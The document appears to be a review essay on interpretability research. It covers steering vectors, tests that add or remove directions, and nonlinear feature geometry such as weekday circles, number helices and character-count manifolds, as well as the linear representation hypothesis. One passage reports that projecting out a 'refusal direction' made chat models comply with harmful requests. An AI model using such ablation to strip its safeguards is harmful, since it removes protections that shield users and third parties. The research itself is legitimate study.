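A steering vector can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on many inputs. For example, if a vector raises a model's preference for an answer by 2 points on 60% of questions and lowers it by 1 point on the other 40%, the average effect is +0.8 points. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes how Tan and colleagues (2024) found this in practice. The effect of steering varied widely between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Some behaviours could not be steered at all, and vectors often failed when the prompt changed.

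To find out why, the thesis tested steering on 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the same kind of vector as Rimsky and colleagues. Vectors were more reliable when the differences between paired activations all pointed in about the same direction as their average, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. The offset claim and the steering claim are therefore connected in practice, since steering worked better where the offsets were more consistent. Researchers can check both signs before steering. The thesis's explanation is that steering fails where the model represents a behaviour nonlinearly. The two signs do not prove this, because badly chosen examples could also produce inconsistent offsets.

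The thesis also compared seven ways of phrasing the training prompts. For a given behaviour, the resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and the seven phrasings tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. So a vector that works is not necessarily the single direction for that behaviour.

Prompting a model can work better than steering it. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues compared ways of making Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. A language model graded each answer on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer with a zero on any of them scored zero overall. Prompting did best, followed by further training of the model, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. The paper also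 tested methods for detecting whether a text contains a concept, and the difference of means was among the best.

AxBench's result seems to conflict with that of Turner and colleagues, whose vectors changed the sentiment of reviews better than a prompt did. But they prompted OPT, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompt was a weak baseline. AxBench does not show that the directions are wrong, since a correct direction can still be a poor way to control a model. It does remove one practical argument for them, that steering gives better control than prompting. Steering is still useful where prompting is impossible or where a model might not follow the prompt.

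### What a successful intervention proves

Turner and colleagues argue that steering is stronger evidence than probing because it shows that models use the information. If adding a vector reliably makes a model write about love, later layers must respond to that change in the activation, which a probe cannot establish.

But a model can respond to a change along a direction that it doesn't rely on in ordinary use. Suppose a later layer computes 2h₁ + 5h₃ from an activation, and h₃ is zero for every real text. Adding (0, 0, 1) to the activation raises the result by 5, which looks like successful steering. On real text, however, the result varies only with h₁. The vectors that Hewitt trained to steer towards unrelated tasks at different strengths suggest that real models also have directions that can change the output but are unused in ordinary operation. Large steering strengths make the problem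 worse because they push activations further from any that the model computes by itself.

Removing a direction is a useful second test. Deleting h₃ changes nothing on real text, which shows that the model did not depend on it. Removal has the opposite weakness from addition, since it can miss a direction the model uses if the model also carries the same information elsewhere. A direction that passes both tests is much more likely to be one the model uses.

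Arditi and colleagues (2024) tested both adding and removing a direction for refusal. They computed a vector by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding this vector made chat models refuse harmless requests, and projecting it out made them comply with harmful ones. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but object to treating them as evidence for a single object. The vector's length affects the result of adding it but not of projecting it out. Projection depends on the choice of coordinates, because it uses the vector to determine how much to remove as well as which direction to move in.

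The objection weakens the experiments' evidence about geometry more than their evidence about behaviour, because the model's refusals did depend on something that the projection removed. To show that the model uses the direction as the researchers suppose, an experiment should also keep the activations realistic, for example by replacing an activation's value along the direction with the value from another real prompt. If the output then changes as expected from the other prompt, the effect is much less likely to come from a route the model does not normally use.

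## Which features do not fit one direction per concept?

Steering with a single vector assumes that a concept varies along a straight line. The days of the week don't fit this assumption because they repeat. If adding a vector v to the activation for any day gave the activation for the next day, adding it seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday, so 7v, and therefore v, would be zero. Placing the days on a circle avoids this problem, because rotating by a seventh of a turn leads from each day to the next and returns to the start after seven steps.

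### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles without looking for days in particular. They grouped the directions in sparse autoencoders' dictionaries by cosine similarity and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's reconstructions, as did the months in a second group's and the years of the 20th century in a third's. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

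Each day on such a circle still has its own direction. If Monday scores 1 along its direction, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest, so a linear classifier works for any single day. But Tuesday and Sunday can't be distinguished along Monday's direction because their scores are the same. Along a slightly different direction, all seven days can have different scores, but the scores won't follow the order of the week. They might run Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, for example.

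Engels and colleagues count something as a two-dimensional feature only if it is irreducible, meaning that no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A place's latitude and longitude vary more or less independently, so they would count as two features. Seven isolated points do not strictly qualify as irreducible either, because a line can pass through two of them and miss the other five. In practice, the researchers scored how closely each group met the definition, and the three circles in GPT-2 all ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups.

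To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On similar questions about months, they got 125 and 143 of 144, respectively. GPT-2 got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, so a model can have the circles and still be unable to do this task. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation for the day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in it with the average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation for the other day. The circle must therefore carry most of the information about the starting day that later layers use.

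### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of them, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They modelled the activation for a number a as a matrix C multiplied by a list of nine functions of a:

h(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)].

The four periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry places the numbers along a line, and each cosine and sine pair places them around a circle, with positions repeating every T numbers. A line and one circle together make a helix, and this formula combines one line with four circles.

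Circles are useful for addition because angles can be added. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Researchers had already found this method, known as the Clock algorithm, in small networks trained only on arithmetic that wraps around. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that general language models use it too.

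To test their formula, they replaced GPT-J's activation for a number with the formula's value and measured how much this raised the score of the correct sum. The model's real activation raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21 and the circles without the line by 6.83. Nine principal components, which match the helix in dimensions, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. The principal components did better than the helix for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving simple equations, so the formula misses something that the model uses for those tasks.

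### Which circle does the calculation use?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The weekday circle suggests a different method, in which a model finds the day two days after Monday by moving two steps around the circle.

The researchers showed this by moving part of an activation from one kind of prompt to another. When they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the result from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. Results of 9 and 21 remained distinct, although both mean September. The model had the correct sum even for many month questions it answered wrongly.

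The model sometimes gave 114 instead of 14. These two numbers have the same angle on any circle whose period divides 100, so the error fits the proposal that the model adds on number circles. Linear probes trained on ordinary sums also found such circles in the model's activations for the questions about days and months, and moving the activations around these circles changed the answers. But Feucht and colleagues had to push the activations to ten times their normal radius to get this effect, so the model may also use something other than the circles.

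The two weekday studies are compatible, because later layers can get the starting day from the weekday circle and still do the arithmetic elsewhere. But Engels and colleagues also called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, which is too strong, at least for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Counting characters along a curve

Some texts, such as old emails, have a fixed line width, so each line ends before a word that would not fit. To predict these breaks, a language model has to count characters, although it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 characters since the last break. The averages lay on a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A single direction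 therefore misses part of this variation, even though a linear probe on an early layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

The thread of a screw shows how both results can be true. The thread advances steadily along the screw's axis, so we can work out how far along the thread a point is from its position along the axis. But moving a point parallel to the axis takes it off the thread. So even a very accurate linear probe does not show that the offset from 41 to 42 matches the offset from 141 to 142.

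The model uses this curve. Removing the subspace that contains it made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Within the six dimensions, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough to represent the number of characters in a line. First, 150 counts along a single direction would either be too close together to tell apart reliably or spread so far that the highest counts had enormous activations. Second, the model has to detect when the count i approaches the line width k. If each were a single number, their dot product would be i × k, which keeps growing as i grows. If they lie on curves, an attention head can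 rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the dot product then peaks just before the line is full. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't, with an AUROC of 0.91.

A sparse dictionary covered the curve with ten directions, each active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. Someone who examined these directions one at a time would find ten sensible features and could miss the curve. A representation can therefore be curved even when sums of a few directions describe the activations well.

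### A sequence stored by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a more serious exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained small recurrent networks to take in up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. After the last symbol, a network's state has to hold the whole sequence. To find out how it does this, they changed part of the state and checked whether only the intended symbols changed in the output.

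The table shows how often this worked for networks of different sizes. All of them repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly.

| Assumed form of storage | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A linear subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
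| Position stored as magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Storage by magnitude works like decimal notation. The digits of 352 have scales of 100, 10 and 1, and subtracting 300 makes 5 the leading digit. In the smallest networks, each symbol has the same direction in every position, but later symbols enter the state at a smaller scale. The network outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives that output as its next input, and subtracts it from the state, so the next symbol then has the largest scale.

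The last row of the table does not prove this on its own, because the same intervention also worked in the largest networks, which have linear subspaces for each position. Better evidence comes from probes of the networks with 64 units. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes could decode the sequence all at once, but probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded. The networks may have learned this method because it saves space. Storage by magnitude needs only 30 directions. A separate direction for each of 30 symbols in each of nine positions would take 270, and up to nine would be active together, which would make superposition difficult.

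The method suits tasks that require recalling symbols in order, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers use it. It is still a clear example of how a trained network can solve its task without a linear subspace for each variable.

### What does a linear representation have to satisfy?

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah responded to an early version of the work on circles. He conceded that "Toy Models of Superposition" had mixed two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they combine linearly. He considered the second more important. In his account, it requires that features combine by addition, so that an activation with several features is the sum of their vectors, and that a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector. If representations fail these requirements, Olah wrote, "it's back to the drawing board". A feature that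 meets them can have several dimensions, with the angle of its vector giving its content.

The weekday circle seems to meet these requirements. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, took web text that ended in the name of a day and substituted each of the other six days. The preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days together and mostly preserved their arrangement, as addition requires. They also varied how strongly a prompt favoured one of two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". When a prompt favoured neither day, activations stayed near one day's direction but lay 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt left no doubt about the day. This fits the second requirement if intensity means confidence. Engels and colleagues also accept that their circles are linear in Olah's sense.

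Storing a symbol's position by magnitude does not fit one direction per concept, because shrinking the symbol's vector moves it to a later position rather than making it less present. The state is still a sum of vectors, but if the same symbol appears twice, both copies lie along one direction and no linear function can separate them. It is less clear whether the number helix fits. A larger value along its straight component means a larger number rather than a more intense one, but that component contributed little to addition.

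One can object that Olah saved the hypothesis by weakening it. Any seven activations fit in a six-dimensional space, so allowing a feature several dimensions rules out very little unless the number of dimensions is small and someone tests both requirements. But the idea was not invented to accommodate the circles. "Toy Models" had already promised an appendix on multidimensional features, though the appendix never appeared. Olah also said he was not at all confident that his definitions would last.

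It is also unclear whether the weekday circle is one two-dimensional feature or seven separate ones. Olah suggested that a model placing midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence for a single feature. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on" moved a day's activation towards the next day and "very early on" towards the previous one. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved the activations about as far as clock times did.

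They then asked the model to predict the hour at which a train leaves on a given day. Moving the day's activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02, while a change of the same size outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. When they moved an early activation around the whole circle, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, one direction per day fits the days of the week better than it first seemed from the circle, although the directions are far from independent. Quantities that vary continuously, such as colour, might behave differently.

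### All features or some?

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a strong hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The small recurrent networks refute the strong hypothesis as a claim about neural networks in general. The circles refute it only if every feature must be one-dimensional. One reader doubted that existing techniques could show whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but with features people cannot interpret. Smith replied that a structure that a network clearly uses, but that doesn't fit the model of separate directions, would be evidence against the strong hypothesis, and cited the circles. Smith later thought the title would have been better with "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong".

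The weak hypothesis has the opposite problem, because one good example proves it and no number of counterexamples can refute it. As Lee and colleagues put it, its defenders can always say that a concept that failed the test was not one of the "some" that the hypothesis covers. They can also redefine the concept, as happened with Othello, where independent evidence supported the new definition.

Lee and colleagues still count a rise in new papers using the term, from 2 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Some of this increase must reflect the growth of interpretability research. A table that sorts papers by how they use the hypothesis better supports their charge that it has become an assumption. The table lists 38 papers that use the hypothesis to justify linear methods, 11 that report supporting examples and 6 that report counterexamples, with some papers in more than one group.

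Papers that assume one direction per concept do not need that assumption for all their results. If a steering vector changes a model's output, the effect is real whether or not the assumption holds, and Lee and colleagues accept that the findings stand as observations about particular models. The assumption matters when researchers interpret those findings. For instance, a sparse dictionary returns directions even where the model represents a concept as a curve.

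Lee and colleagues want every claim to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. The model matters because recurrent networks with 1,024 units formed linear subspaces, while those with 64 units did not form them on the same task. The data matter too. In vision models, Sonthalia and colleagues found a consistent direction for the change from clean to dirty within one kind of scene, such as kitchens or carpets, in 99.5% of cases, but directions carried over between kinds of scene in only 51.8%.

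Even specifying all of these, along with the tolerated error, can leave the shape of a representation open. Lee and colleagues propose a definition that allows a concept's value to be a list of numbers, so the days of the week count as linear if a linear function can recover the cosine and sine of each day's angle. Yet the same survey lists them as a counterexample. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku would also count as linear at any reasonable tolerance, because the linear probe was so accurate. Showing that a concept lies along a single line therefore also requires testing whether its offsets are constant.

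### Alternatives from word embeddings

Word-embedding researchers had looked for alternatives to directions years earlier, because directions do not suit hierarchies well. Every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog, and cosine similarity cannot express this because it does not depend on the order of the two words. In the order embeddings of Vendrov and colleagues (2016), one concept falls under another if every entry of its vector is at least as large as the matching entry of the other's. With "animal" at (1, 1), "dog" at (3, 2) and "car" at (4, 0), a dog counts as an animal and a car does not. Box embeddings represent concepts as boxes that can lie inside one another. The hyperbolic embeddings of Nickel and Kiela (2017) use a curved space in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of branches in a tree grows the same way with depth,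 so these embeddings can fit a large hierarchy into few dimensions.

The main interpretability papers on nonlinear features did not build on order or hyperbolic embeddings. Engels et al. and Csordás et al. both discuss word-vector analogies as background, but neither mentions these embeddings when reviewing earlier work. The idea of looking for circles came from research on small networks trained on modular arithmetic. In a footnote, Lee et al. mention the alternative ways to represent hierarchy.

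When Park and colleagues extended their theory to hierarchies, they still used ordinary directions. They predicted that the offset from "animal" to "mammal" would be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". They found that it nearly was, but that this failed when they replaced the vector for "animal" with a random one. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast close to trivial. A random vector is almost perpendicular to "mammal", so subtracting it from "mammal" leaves an offset that points partly away from the random vector.

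*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) comes closer to the older ideas. It treats an attribute such as "can fly" as a direction with a threshold, and a concept as the region where activations pass the thresholds for all its attributes. "Eagle" has all the attributes of "bird" and more, so its region lies inside the region for "bird". Comparing scores attribute by attribute is much like comparing vectors entry by entry in an order embedding, but Xiong derives the idea from formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory of how shared attributes define concepts.

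Researchers chose the geometry of order and hyperbolic embeddings in advance, so these embeddings could not show how language models represent hierarchies. Researchers could still have used them to form predictions to test in language models, for example that activations for general words like "animal" lie closer to the centre than those for specific words like "dog".
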